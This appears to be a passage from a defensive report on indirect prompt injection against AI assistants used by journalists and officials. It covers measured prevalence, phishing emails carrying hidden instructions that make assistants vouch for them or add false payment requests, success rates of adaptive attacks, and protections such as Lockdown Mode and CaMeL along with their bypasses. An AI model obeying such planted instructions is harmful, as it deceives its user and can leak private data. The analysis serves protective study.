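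For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched for 3,963 phrases in about half of the October 2025 Common Crawl archive. That half covered 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). The search produced 27,860 matches. After manual review, they confirmed 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. These pages belonged to only 285 hosts. Two catalogues of internet-connected servers brought the total to 15,387 instructions, but the researchers retrieved only matching records from these, so the extra cases don't help estimate how common the practice is.

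In the Common Crawl data, website operators had planted 81% of the instructions on their own sites. Another 18% were in material that other people had posted on a platform, such as job advertisements. Only 220, or just under 2%, were in comments and similar posts by ordinary users. Across the full set, about 4,000 instructions were meant to protect a site's content from AI systems, about 3,000 to identify bots, and about 1,500 to improve or damage a reputation. The instructions were aimed at types of software, such as search tools, customer-support agents and hiring systems, rather than at specific people.

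54 templates accounted for 95% of the instructions, which suggests that most people who plant these instructions copy the wording from others. Copying makes the instructions easier to filter, but it also means that a template that worked well could spread quickly.

The two studies support each other less than they seem to, because both relied on Common Crawl and searches for known phrases. Common Crawl leaves out most social media and all private mailboxes. Someone attacking one reporter would probably send her an email or invitation, which neither study could have found. The studies are good evidence that most planted instructions on public websites are crude and untargeted, but they provide almost no evidence about targeted attacks.

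By the summer, some attackers were after money. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites designed to manipulate AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments. These sites, too, were aimed at any agent that visited.

### Phishing emails that also address the assistant

Email is closer to the threat that journalists and officials face. On 7 October 2026, the security company Barracuda described a phishing campaign whose messages addressed both the recipient and her AI assistant. The recipient saw what looked like ordinary internal correspondence with a password-protected attachment, and opening the attachment would lead to stolen credentials or malware (Mascellino, 2026, *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*). If she overlooked the email, text hidden in it could make her assistant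 describe it as legitimate or urgent, and so persuade her to open the email.

In this attack, the assistant makes the phishing more convincing and does not need to send any data itself. Blocking its outside communication would therefore stop data theft through the assistant but not the deception. The attack resembles Or Yair's demonstration with Gemini notifications, in which the assistant passed on a lie as if it were its own message.

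Barracuda's campaign counts as observed in use. The sample came from a public-sector domain, which helped it get past filters that judge a sender's reputation, but doesn't mean officials were the intended victims. Barracuda does not say how widespread the campaign was. Another of its examples, an invoice email, contained instructions for the assistant to add a false request to change a supplier's payment details, which suggests ordinary fraud.

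Criminals can also buy tools for such attacks. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* describes advertisements on closed criminal forums for programs that generate emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages containing instructions for AI systems. Prices start at about $150 a month. Proofpoint considers these tools experimental, and in one case doubts that an assistant would process the planted text as the seller intended. *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) dates the research to July 2026 and notes that Proofpoint had not established that these attacks were widespread.

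An advertisement is evidence that a seller expects buyers, not that the product works. But the list of products is relevant to targeted attacks, because an attacker can send three of the four (emails, documents and invitations) to a chosen person. Before such tools existed, a phishing group would have had to read the research and experiment for itself. Now it can pay someone else to do that, as governments pay spyware vendors, though for far less money and with no assurance of quality.

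Steve Wilson, who founded OWASP's project on the security of generative AI, has seen the same signs of experimentation and the same sales. He told ReversingLabs, a software security company, that he had not seen evidence of "a routine, large-scale email attack technique yet". His judgement fits the other evidence, but a targeted attack would be neither routine nor large-scale.

### How often an attack works

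The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of test attempts in which the model followed the planted instruction. Published rates vary widely, mainly because the tests use different models, protections and attacks.

In 5,200 trials, Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 models to summarise web pages containing some of the instructions they had found. When the pages were given as plain text, smaller models followed the instructions up to 8% of the time. When the pages kept their structure, which gives the model clues about where each passage belongs, the rate was between 0.2% and 1.1%. Most of the instructions were crude and planted for other purposes, so a skilled attacker would probably do better. But many asked for something trivial, such as random numbers, and a model might be less willing to hand over a user's mail.

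At the other extreme, ReversingLabs reports on a laboratory test by the security company Forcepoint in which text planted in an email took over an AI summariser. The summaries contained only information from the planted text, with no sign that the email said anything else. The Forcepoint researcher Ben Gibney said that the attack "succeeds reliably in production conditions". But the test used a single summariser with no protections, whereas the large providers add filters and train their models to resist such text. The result is therefore a poor estimate of the risk to someone using a major assistant, though it is a fair warning to anyone building a simple mail summariser.

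A laboratory rate also measures only how often the model obeys a message it has read. To succeed against a particular reporter, an email first has to get past the spam filter, and the assistant then has to read it. If half of an attacker's messages pass the filter, the assistant reads half of those, and the model obeys 4% of the ones it reads, 1% of the messages succeed. Stealing data also requires a working way to get it out, which reduces the chance further.

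### Why adaptive attackers do better

Many tests use a fixed set of attacks, which makes it easy to compare models. But a developer can train a model against those attacks or similar ones, and its score then improves more than its resistance to new attacks. An adaptive attacker studies each failure and changes the next attempt. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) draws on a study of 14 models to propose an adaptive method that changes one variable at a time, so that testers can tell which change made an attack work.

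An average success rate can also understate the risk to a target. Suppose a test set has 100 messages, of which 99 never work and one always does. The average success rate is 1%, but an attacker who has tried all 100 on his own account will send his target only the one that works.

Real models are less predictable than that, but a good attack can work much better than an average one. Ye and colleagues showed in tests how much the style of a passage can matter, and an attacker who keeps trying different styles is in effect searching for the one that works best. Aim Labs and Or Yair did this kind of search by hand to get around the defences of Copilot and Gemini.

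Some adaptive tests give the attacker more help than he would have in practice. OpenAI's automated attacker, for example, could read the agent's private reasoning. A real attacker can rehearse on his own account, but he can't copy the target's mailbox, memory and settings, and the provider may change the model before he sends anything. The provider can also notice an account that tests hundreds of variations. The risk from a skilled attacker is probably higher than the estimate from a fixed test set and lower than the estimate from an adaptive test with privileged access.

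### Repeated attempts against one person

State hackers and hired groups can keep trying for years, so they may eventually succeed even if each attempt is unlikely to work. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the result of one does not affect the chances of the others, the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | At least one success in 10 attempts | In 100 attempts | In 1,000 attempts |
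|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 57% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.2% | 2% | 18% | 86% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker needs 69 attempts for an even chance of succeeding at least once, compared with 693 if the chance is 0.1%. At two messages a week, 69 attempts would take about eight months and 693 would take more than six and a half years. A provider that cuts the success rate from 1% to 0.1% therefore gives a person at risk much more protection, even though neither rate is zero.

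Real attempts are not independent, and this can change the answer a lot. One reason is that some people's setups are much more vulnerable than others. Suppose an attack succeeds 10% of the time against one user in ten, because of which assistant she uses and how she has set it up, and never succeeds against the other nine. The average success rate is still 1%. But after 100 attempts against a randomly chosen user, the chance that at least one succeeds is only about 10%, compared with the 63% the formula gives, because the attacker is almost certain to succeed against a vulnerable user and can't succeed against the rest.

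Most people in the example are at lower risk than the formula predicts, but the vulnerable user is at much higher risk than the average rate. An individual has no easy way of knowing which group she is in.

Detection usually lowers the attacker's chances. A hundred strange messages to one mailbox are easier to notice than one, and the provider may block the sender or train its model on the messages. The attacker's chances rise as he learns what works, though he has to learn most of it in rehearsal. Product changes can lower or raise his chances, since a new model may resist an old attack and a new connector may give that attack another route.

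The same arithmetic applies when an attacker sends one message to each of 100 people. An attacker who wants a particular document can try everyone in the newsroom who has a copy. These attempts aren't independent either, because if the whole newsroom uses the same assistant with the same settings, a message that fails against one person will probably fail against most of the others, and one that works may work against many.

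### Whether states need this route

A government that can already read a target's phone has little reason to attack her AI assistant, which usually exposes less. Spyware still works, as Citizen Lab showed with the Belgrade rector's phone. Malwarebytes' *Leaks show Intellexa burning zero-days to keep Predator spyware running* puts the price of a reliable attack on Chrome at $100,000 to $300,000, which spyware vendors can afford because governments pay them millions.

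Attackers without spyware can still steal passwords. *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says* (Stan, 2026) describes a China-aligned group that impersonated a former White House official and an Anthropic employee to get AI policy experts' logins. These experts are probably more likely than most people to use AI assistants, yet the group used an old method on them. Microsoft's *Email threat landscape Q2 2026 trends and insights* (2026) found that stealing credentials was still the main aim of malicious payloads in email. That finding covers email attacks in general, most of which are presumably ordinary crime, but it suggests passwords are still easy enough to steal. Proofpoint speculates that most attackers have not started targeting AI systems because targeting people still works so well.

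The opposing argument starts with cost. A subscription costs $150 a month, while a spyware licence costs millions. A licence also limits how many phones a government can watch at once, and may cost more if the phones are abroad. An email to an AI assistant costs the same wherever the target lives. The attack can reach years of mail and documents in cloud storage without touching the target's phone, so a forensic examination of the phone might find nothing. Zero-click attacks on phones are also getting more expensive, which should make other routes more appealing.

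Some evidence suggests that governments that own spyware also use cheaper methods. Access Now points out that Egypt had bought Predator, yet hackers tried to phish the accounts of two prominent Egyptian critics. This supports the point only if Egypt hired the hackers, which is unproven. Serbia is a stronger example because it combines bought spyware, home-made spyware and phone-extraction tools. A government with several tools seems to choose among them according to the target, the cost and the opportunity.

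One weakness of the cost argument is that it compares prompt injection with spyware, when phishing is the closer competitor. Phishing is also cheap, works across borders and reaches cloud data, and it has a long record of success. A stolen password usually gives the attacker everything in the account, not just what one set of injected instructions can extract through an assistant. A client who can't afford Pegasus would therefore have reason to choose prompt injection only if it worked better than phishing.

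Prompt injection could work better for an attacker than phishing alone in at least two situations. One is when the target is hard to phish because she uses a physical security key or has learned to distrust unexpected messages. Keir Giles's attacker needed several weeks of correspondence to get around the second login step on his accounts, but an attacker who injects a prompt into an assistant already connected to the mailbox doesn't have to get past a login. The other is when the attacker is sending a phishing email anyway and can add text for the assistant with almost no extra effort. Barracuda has already observed this second pattern, so prompt injection is more likely to reach journalists and officials this way first.

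On this evidence, a journalist, activist or official is much more likely to face ordinary phishing this year than prompt injection aimed at her assistant. Where police can arrest her, they are also more likely to seize her phone than anyone is to attack her assistant this way. An attempt is plausible, especially as part of a phishing email, and someone has quite possibly already tried it on a person like her without anyone noticing. Successfully stealing data through a major assistant is less likely, because the attacker would need to know her setup, get past defences that change without notice and find a way to get the data out. These are inferences, and nobody has published the data needed to estimate a yearly probability.

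The order could change for one person before it changes for everyone. Suppose a reporter protects her accounts with security keys, keeps her phone updated, and lives beyond the reach of the government she writes about, but lets an AI assistant read her whole mailbox. She has closed or narrowed most of the routes this government has used against other people, so the assistant may now be the easiest one left.

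## Test what providers' protections block

When an assistant is the easiest remaining way to reach someone, her safety depends heavily on the provider's protections. Probabilistic protections, such as training the model or scanning what it reads, make a planted instruction less likely to work. Deterministic protections remove a capability, such as loading live web pages, so the model can't use it no matter what it has read.

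### Lowering the odds or removing a capability

The usual scanner is a classifier, like those in Gemini and Copilot, and it must almost never flag legitimate mail. For someone who gets 200 emails a day, a 1% false alarm rate would flag two legitimate messages daily, and one of them could be from a source. Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, say that many existing classifiers don't meet this standard and that developers have to keep retraining them as attacks change.

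Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested two of Meta's classifiers on 8,400 emails written in ordinary office language. Half of the emails contained a claim that someone had already authorised the assistant to act. The classifiers scored 0.43 and 0.59 at identifying these emails, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The test was hard because the classifiers were given only the email, not what the user had allowed, but any scanner that checks only incoming mail has the same limitation.

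Developers can also train the assistant's model to ignore instructions in what it reads, but this can backfire. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian compared Llama 3.3 with SecAlign, a version of it trained to resist prompt injection. When users asked only for emails to be read, Llama replied to about half of them and SecAlign to more than 85%. Both models also read 4,300 emails containing human-written injections, with instructions to flag anything suspicious. Neither model sent anything, but Llama flagged 90% of the injections and SecAlign only 55%. An assistant that ignores an attack without mentioning it is not much use to a reporter who needs to know that someone is targeting her. These results concern one open model, and other developers may train theirs better.

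Tests that use only fixed attacks miss much of the weakness. In another of their experiments, fewer than 1% of a fixed set of attacks succeeded against an email assistant, but 96.7% succeeded when the attacks could adapt to its responses. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that defences that had done well against fixed attacks failed between 29.5% and 82% of the time against an attacker who knew the defence and the user's task and could watch the agent's inputs and outputs.

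AttriGuard, He and colleagues' own defence, reruns each step with the outside material altered so that the assistant is much less likely to follow instructions in it. Suppose an assistant reads the inbox and then proposes to forward a document. If it doesn't propose this in the rerun, the proposal probably came from the inbox rather than the user, and AttriGuard blocks it. AttriGuard stopped every fixed attack and held the adaptive attacker to a 6.6% success rate on Google's Gemini 2.5, using about twice the usual number of tokens. He and colleagues think such a well-informed attacker is unlikely in practice, so the real rate should be lower. They also say that AttriGuard is not provably robust.

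With enough attempts, an attacker can get past any protection that only lowers the odds of success. But if the assistant has no way to send data out by a certain route, repeated attempts to steal data by that route won't help. The attacker has to find another route or a bug in the block itself.

### ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode

OpenAI announced a deterministic setting of this kind, Lockdown Mode, on 13 February 2026. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes the intended users as a small group with high security needs, "such as executives or security teams at prominent organizations". At first the setting was available only on plans for companies, universities, health services and teachers, where an administrator had to turn it on. Freelance reporters and activists with personal accounts could not use it before 4 June, when OpenAI began extending it to those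 accounts, which The Next Web reports include free ones.

OpenAI's Lockdown Mode is mainly meant to block the last step of a data theft, when the data leaves. In this mode, ChatGPT reads only copies of pages that OpenAI already holds, so browsing sends nothing outside OpenAI's network. OpenAI's current help page, *Lockdown Mode*, lists all the changes.

| Feature | With Lockdown Mode on |
|---|---|
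| Web browsing | Stored copies only, which may be old or missing |
| Images in answers | May not appear. Image uploads and image generation still work. |
| Deep research and agent mode | Off |
| Code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editing space | Cannot connect to the network, even with the user's approval |
| File downloads for data analysis | Off. ChatGPT can still work on files the user uploads. |
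| Connected apps, personal account | No live access or changes where these conflict with the mode's protections |
| Connected apps, managed workspace | The administrator decides |
| Memory, file uploads and sharing of conversations | Unchanged |
| Use of conversations to train models | Unchanged |
| Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant | Network access unchanged |

Lockdown Mode would have stopped ShadowLeak, the 2025 attack that stole email through Deep Research, because Deep Research does not run in that mode. On a personal account, it would probably also have kept the agent out of the live mailbox. The setting therefore protects more than its stated purpose suggests, since an assistant that can't open the mailbox can't read the attacker's email or the reporter's correspondence with her sources.

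The mode does much less against deception. A planted instruction in an uploaded file or a stored web page still reaches the model and can make an answer wrong. If an official uploads a lobbyist's report and asks for a summary, the mode does not stop instructions planted in the report from slanting the summary. OpenAI acknowledges this and says the mode does not guarantee against data theft either. It names three remaining risks: apps that are still enabled, unforeseen combinations of features, and new techniques.

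In November 2026, TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* reported that the security company Check Point had found a way around Lockdown Mode through a fault in the application surrounding the model, and that OpenAI had fixed the fault on its servers. The bypass doesn't undermine the idea of removing a capability, but users have to trust that OpenAI's code really removes it. Engineers can at least find and fix a fault in ordinary code, as Apple did with the flaw that Graphite used.

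Willison (2026) welcomed Lockdown Mode because it cuts outside communication, the last of his three conditions for data theft, and doesn't leave that decision to an AI system that an attacker might mislead. He also concluded that if some users need Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT's default settings don't offer robust protection against a determined attempt to extract data.

Lockdown Mode is stricter for individuals than for many employees. In a managed workspace, the administrator chooses which apps, and which actions within them, remain available, because some work depends on apps. OpenAI advises against using any untrusted app in the mode, and against letting even trusted apps make changes that an outsider might see. It rates reading through a trusted app as medium risk, because reading makes no visible change but can still supply the private data an attacker wants. A newspaper that turns on Lockdown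 Mode but leaves its mail connector running has chosen to accept some risk, and its reporters should know that.

Users can also switch the mode off for one chat, which is sensible if the chat concerns only public information. But memory stays on, so a reporter should first check what ChatGPT has stored about her work, or turn memory off.

Alongside the mode, OpenAI introduced "Elevated Risk" labels, which warn users about certain features that connect to the network but don't block anything. Each label explains what changes when the user enables the feature. OpenAI plans to remove a label once it judges that its safeguards adequately address the risk.

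### Protections on the phone

OpenAI's Lockdown Mode resembles Apple's in name and approach. Apple's version came out with iOS 16 in September 2022. It blocks most types of message attachment, disables link previews and some complex web technologies, and rejects FaceTime calls from people the user has never called. An accessory or computer can connect only while the phone is unlocked. The user can't turn most of these restrictions on or off individually.

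Lockdown Mode also blocks invitations to Apple services, including the Home app, from anyone the user has not invited before. *Experiencing Apple's Lockdown Mode* (Mader, Eichenmüller and colleagues, 2024, since revised) cites findings by Marczak and others that the mode can block and reveal a Pegasus attack that exploited HomeKit. Stelios Kouloglou's first Pegasus infection, in October 2022, left a trace in HomeKit too. Apple had released Lockdown Mode less than six weeks earlier, but his phone was running iOS 15.5, which doesn't have it.

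Apple said in March 2026 that it knew of no successful mercenary spyware attack on a device with Lockdown Mode on. MacTrast's *iPhones in Lockdown Mode Have Never Been Hacked* quotes Donncha Ó Cearbhaill of Amnesty International, who said that he and his colleagues had seen no evidence of one either. Amnesty has no commercial interest in the answer, and its laboratory examines the phones of people whom spyware operators target. But the forensic record has gaps. If few targets use Lockdown Mode, few successful attacks on it would come to light even if it failed fairly often. The record makes it likely that the mode stops many attacks, but can't show that it stops all of them.

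The evidence that Lockdown Mode helps protect seized phones is weaker. The FBI could not get into US reporter Hannah Natanson's iPhone, which had the mode on when agents took it. Mader and colleagues note that nobody can say for certain that the mode was the reason.

They also note that Lockdown Mode mainly resists technical attacks from outside and does little when an attacker persuades the owner to give something away. An instruction planted for an assistant is closer to persuasion. It can arrive in a plain email with no attachment or malformed file, so most of the mode's restrictions have nothing to block.

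Apple's lists of Lockdown Mode features for iOS 16 to 18 include no restrictions on AI, and they predate Siri AI, the chatbot-like assistant that came with iOS 27 in September 2026. Owners should therefore not assume that Lockdown Mode limits what Siri AI can read. They need to check Siri's settings separately, and those are confusing. The security researcher Will Dormann (2026) found that iOS 27 has no single switch for Apple Intelligence, Apple's name for its AI features, and that the upgrade turned those features back on for people who had disabled them. Users can block individual features and choose "Siri Classic" over Siri AI under Screen Time, in the Content & Privacy Restrictions, but Dormann could not tell which combination of these settings involved the least AI. Days later the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, published Klosowski's guide *How to Limit What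 Apple's New Siri AI Can Access* (2026). At-risk users who turned Apple Intelligence off before September should check their settings again.

Google's counterpart for phones, Advanced Protection, arrived with Android 16 in 2025. *6 ways Advanced Protection on Android keeps you safe* (Lee, 2026) lists elected officials, journalists and public figures among the people the feature is meant to protect from targeted attacks. One switch turns on the strictest settings across the phone and apps such as Chrome and Google Messages, and prevents anyone from disabling the built-in scans for harmful apps and scams. On supported phones, a new USB connection can only charge the device while the screen is locked. This should make it harder for police to extract data from a seized phone with a plug-in tool, although a connection made before the phone locked stays open. Intrusion Logging, which keeps records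 for forensic examiners, must be turned on separately.

On Android 17, Advanced Protection also restricts the accessibility service, which lets an app read the screen and press buttons for the user, to verified accessibility tools. Google intended this to stop fraudulent apps, but it should also block any AI agent that operates the phone through the service, unless Google has verified the agent as an accessibility tool. The restriction would not have stopped the 2025 attack on Gemini through notifications, because the notification reader was a feature of Google's own assistant. Google's improved classifiers protect every Gemini user by default, but they only make attacks less likely to succeed.

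WhatsApp's Strict Account Settings, which Meta introduced in January 2026, are also turned on with a single switch. They block attachments and media from people outside the user's contacts and silence calls from unknown numbers. This removes some of the material zero-click spyware has relied on, but it helps less against an instruction written as ordinary text or one sent from a contact's hijacked account.

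### Assistants that separate planning from reading

Lockdown Mode protects an assistant by turning features off. Researchers have tried to keep the features and rebuild the assistant so that outside text can't direct it. The best-known design, CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025), builds on a 2023 idea of Willison's. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes how CaMeL works.

Suppose an editor asks her assistant to find the agenda in Tuesday's email and send it to Maria.

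1. One model, the planner, sees only her request. It writes a short program: find the email, extract the agenda, look up Maria's address in the contacts, send the agenda there.
2. An ordinary piece of software, the interpreter, runs the program and fetches the email.
3. A second model, the reader, extracts the agenda from the email. It has no tools, so it can't send or delete anything.
4. The interpreter stores the agenda with a tag recording where it came from. The planner never reads it.
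5. Before sending, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy, such as a rule that private documents may go only to people the editor has named.

An instruction planted in the email reaches only the reader. It can corrupt the agenda, but it can't add a step that sends the editor's other files elsewhere, because the planner finished the program before the email was opened.

CaMeL blocked every attack in He and colleagues' tests, but usefulness fell by about 20% and token use rose roughly fivefold. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports a smaller increase, to about 2.8 times the tokens on the median task. That figure comes from one model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, so the two are not directly comparable.

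Much of the protection comes from the policy check in the last step. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports a rerun of CaMeL with the check on and off. With the check off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded on a model called MiMo-v2.5. Turning it on blocked every attack but made CaMeL far less useful. A newer system, Randori, kept near-perfect security in the same tests with no loss of usefulness, which suggests that CaMeL's loss is partly due to how it was engineered.

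Some attacks get past any such design because the user has asked the assistant to do what a document says. If she tells it to pay the bill in a file, anyone who can edit the file can change the amount or the payee. *The LLMbda Calculus* found that four independent systems failed or gave up on much the same few cases, and treats these cases as the limit of the approach. People at risk can avoid many of these attacks by not asking an assistant to "deal with" a document from outside.

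Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen are harder to protect this way. The planner has to write its program without seeing the screen, so it must prepare for every cookie notice and login page that might appear. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes such an agent. Its plans had about 40 branches on average, compared with fewer than four for CaMeL's plans on ordinary office tasks, and it kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. The design stops an attacker from adding actions, but a web page can still mislead the model that reads the screen. For example, an advertisement that looks like a cookie notice could push the agent down a branch that the planner wrote for another purpose. Policies help less here because the same click could close a window or delete a file.

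CaMeL's planner also can't adapt to anything it would need to read first, such as the times someone suggests for a meeting. Jacob and colleagues therefore let the reader pass the planner a few harmless types of data: numbers, yes-or-no answers, and choices from a prewritten list. In their calendar test, which used 100 pairs of simulated people, the reader could pass on "Friday 15:00" but not a request for the user's diary. They also tried the approach with agents for shopping and for fixing software.

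| Task | Attacks that succeeded, before and after | Tasks completed, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling a meeting | 63% → 0% | 90% → 91% |
| Online shopping | 31.7% → 0% | 21.8% → 22.4% |
| Fixing software bugs | 98.9% → 0% | 68.3% → 45% |

The protection did not reduce performance when the planner needed only a few numbers or choices. The bug-fixing agent did worse because it needed details that people had explained in sentences. Much of a reporter's work also depends on written explanations. Her assistant could safely book an interview, but it couldn't use this method to decide what to do next from a source's long email. It could still summarise the email, since the reader can show her its summary without passing it through the planner. The summary might be false, though, because Jacob and colleagues do not try to prevent deception. They also needed considerable trial and error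 to design the list of permitted data for the bug-fixing agent, and someone would have to repeat that work for every new kind of task.

### The Rule of Two and confirmation

Meta's Agents Rule of Two, from October 2025, is a simpler guide for people who build or configure agents. Within one session, an agent should do no more than two of three things: process untrusted content, access private data or sensitive systems, and change something or communicate externally. If it needs to do all three, a person should supervise it. The rule resembles Willison's three conditions for data theft, but it also covers damage such as deleting files.

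A newsroom could apply the rule to tips from the public. One assistant would read the tips and search the reporters' notes but couldn't send anything. Another could send emails but would see only material that staff had written. This would be less convenient, because someone would have to move information between the two assistants. An assistant with only two of the three properties can still do harm. For example, one that reads strangers' mail and can delete messages could destroy something important even without access to private data.

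The most common form of supervision is requiring the user's confirmation before a message is sent. The assistant drafts a reply to Maria, the product displays the address, text and attachments, and nothing goes out until the editor presses a button. The product itself has to enforce the pause and display the actual message. If the product relies on the model's description instead, a misled model may describe a harmless message.

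If the user has to confirm an action, the attacker has to persuade the user, and a patient attacker can do that, as Keir Giles found. Frequent requests also make confirmation less effective. In Mader's three months with Apple's Lockdown Mode, most of the warnings concerned harmless events, such as somebody sharing contact details, and became an annoyance. A reporter who has to approve thirty ordinary actions a day will probably not read the next one carefully. Confirmation should therefore be reserved for steps that send data to someone new or can't be undone.

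### Where each protection acts

An attack on an assistant has to get through several steps, and most protections cover only one or two of them.

| Step | What stops or limits it | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Material arrives | ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode stops live browsing and, on personal accounts, most live access to apps. Apple's Lockdown Mode and WhatsApp's strict settings block some files and invitations from strangers. | Ordinary emails and messages in other assistants, uploaded files, stored copies of web pages |
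| Model follows it | Training and classifiers make this less likely. Separating the planner from the reader prevents outside text from adding actions. | New wording, false facts, and tasks where the user told the assistant to obey a document |
| Data is reached | Disconnecting accounts. The Rule of Two, if the agent gives up private data. | Anything in the conversation, in memory or in uploaded files |
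| Data leaves | ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode closes most routes. CaMeL's policies and confirmation check individual actions. | Apps an administrator left on, faults in the software, a user who approves too quickly |
| Access persists | Deleting memories and scheduled tasks. ChatGPT's separate list of sessions lets users log out a stranger's device. | False memories, since ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode leaves memory unchanged |

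The table also shows why a reporter shouldn't rely on a single setting. ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode is strongest at stopping data from leaving but does nothing about a false memory, while a classifier may catch the instruction that would have created that memory. Using both leaves an attacker with fewer routes, each less likely to succeed.

### Lost features, low uptake and cost

The usual complaint about these protections is that they remove what people wanted from the product. The Next Web notes that Lockdown Mode removes most of what makes ChatGPT's agent and research features useful. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, quoted by Willison, said the mode is "not meant for everyone" but that the trade-off is worthwhile for people at elevated risk because of who they are or what they work on. This is a fair answer for a reporter who uses ChatGPT to edit drafts. It is less satisfying for one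 who relies on deep research to get through thousands of pages of public records, although she can turn the mode off for that chat if it contains nothing private.

Some loss of usefulness is probably unavoidable. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that no fixed rule can block every attack without also blocking legitimate requests, such as a genuine approval sent by email. Their argument is informal, but it fits the measurements above, in which usefulness held up on narrow tasks and fell on open-ended ones.

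Low uptake may be the bigger problem. Mader and colleagues interviewed democracy activists and found that many of the people Apple's Lockdown Mode is meant for may not know about it. To turn it on, a user has to scroll to the bottom of a settings menu, read a long explanation, confirm twice, enter the passcode and restart the phone. Apple says most people are never targeted by such attacks, which justifies keeping the mode optional but doesn't explain why it is so hard to find. Google and OpenAI each offer a simpler single switch, and personal users can find OpenAI's under Settings, then Security. Activists still need to know these protections exist, and newsrooms and digital-rights groups will have to do much of the work of informing them.

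Users who do turn a mode on may not keep it on. When Apple's Lockdown Mode blocks a file in Messages, it hides the file's name, and the only workaround it offers is to disable the mode completely. Mader and colleagues want exceptions for chosen contacts or files, which would make the mode easier to use but also give attackers a reason to impersonate those contacts or hijack their accounts. Only one of the researchers kept the study's diary, and none was at risk, so the study is limited evidence of how someone under real threat would weigh the inconvenience. Other testers had an easier time, and one who used the mode for two months reported very little friction.

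The provider bears most of the cost. An assistant that uses three to five times as many tokens is expensive to run for a large number of users, most of whom no government will ever target. Providers could offer the expensive design only to people who ask for it, as OpenAI does with its restrictions, or wait for better models. Jacob and colleagues note that their protected bug-fixing agent scored 45%, close to the 48% that an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had scored without protection. On that task, using the protected agent would be like using a somewhat older assistant, which many reporters would accept to keep their sources' names from an attacker.

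## Detect, investigate and warn

Some attacks will get past any of these protections, and someone then has to work out what happened. A few laboratories can do this for phones, but they need to examine the attacked device. An AI assistant runs mostly on its provider's servers, so its user has no such device to hand over.

### What makes phone investigations possible

Phones keep crash reports, system messages and usage records so that engineers can fix bugs, and spyware sometimes leaves traces in them. On Android, these traces soon disappear, but people often ask for help months or years after an attack. Amnesty International's *Android Intrusion Logging as a new source of data* (2026) explains that new system messages overwrite old ones in a fixed-size store, and that the phone keeps only a few crash files. Gillies and Carthy-Wilmot, in *Android Intrusion Logs*, say the older logs lasted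 hours rather than months.

Amnesty's Security Lab offers a free program, the Mobile Verification Toolkit (MVT), for analysing whatever traces survive on a phone. MVT arranges the phone's records in a timeline, compares them with lists of indicators, such as web domains that researchers have tied to particular spyware, and saves any matches in a separate file. A clean result means only that nothing matched the lists, so MVT is better at detecting known spyware than new spyware.

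Since May 2026, some Android phones have offered Intrusion Logging, an optional part of Google's Advanced Protection that is a much better source of evidence. Amnesty calls it the first feature from a major phone maker designed specifically to help examiners detect advanced attacks. Amnesty advised Google on the design, and Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Android's Intrusion Logging turns the tables on spyware* names Reporters Without Borders as another partner.

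By default, the phone encrypts its log of security events and uploads it to Google once a day. The log includes:

- when someone locked or unlocked the phone;
- commands and file transfers from a connected computer;
- apps that someone installed or removed, and programs that started;
- the web domains and network addresses that apps contacted.

Amnesty gives the example of someone seizing a phone without a warrant and later returning it. The log could show that they unlocked the phone, installed an app and removed it before giving the phone back. Citizen Lab found a similar sequence on a Jordanian activist's phone, but it had to rely on traces that happened to survive. The log also helps with one-click attacks, which send the browser through a hostile site before showing a harmless page. The owner may notice nothing, but MVT can later find the hostile domain in the log.

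Intrusion Logging can't recover earlier events, so the owner has to turn it on before an attack. In May it worked only on Google's Pixel phones, but Lee wrote in October that it was available on devices with Android 17. Google's *Log your Android device activity with Advanced Protection* warns that the phone may record fewer events when it is very busy, and that Chrome's domain lookups may be missing unless the user changes two settings. Spyware with enough control of the phone could presumably also interfere with events before the daily upload, but it couldn't delete those already uploaded.

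### Why an assistant leaves less to examine

Intrusion Logging would reveal little about prompt injection. If a planted email made ChatGPT search a reporter's mailbox, her phone's log might show the ChatGPT app contacting OpenAI, as it does whenever she uses the app. If a scheduled task had started the search, the phone might not have been involved. In the ShadowLeak test, the stolen data was sent from OpenAI's servers.

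Some evidence would remain outside the provider's systems. The email with the instructions might still be in the mailbox, and the assistant might have left a sent message or a new calendar event. The mail provider may also have a record of the connector's access. A helper should save all of this, since she may not be able to get any other evidence. A planted email alone proves only that someone attempted an injection.

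The evidence is also harder to interpret than a trace of spyware. Predator's processes clearly didn't belong in the temporary folder where Amnesty found them, but an assistant routinely searches mailboxes and opens documents. An investigator has to show that the planted text caused the search and that the user didn't ask for it.

To test whether a suspicious email caused the assistant's action, an investigator could borrow AttriGuard's method and repeat the request with and without the email. Because a model's responses vary, the investigator would need many runs. If the assistant opened the document in 60 of 100 runs with the email and in none of 100 without it, the email would be the likely cause. The test needs the same model, settings and surrounding material as the original request. A provider might be able to recreate those, but an outside laboratory usually couldn't, especially after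 the provider had changed the model. This is an inference from how assistants work, and no public investigation is known to have tried the test.

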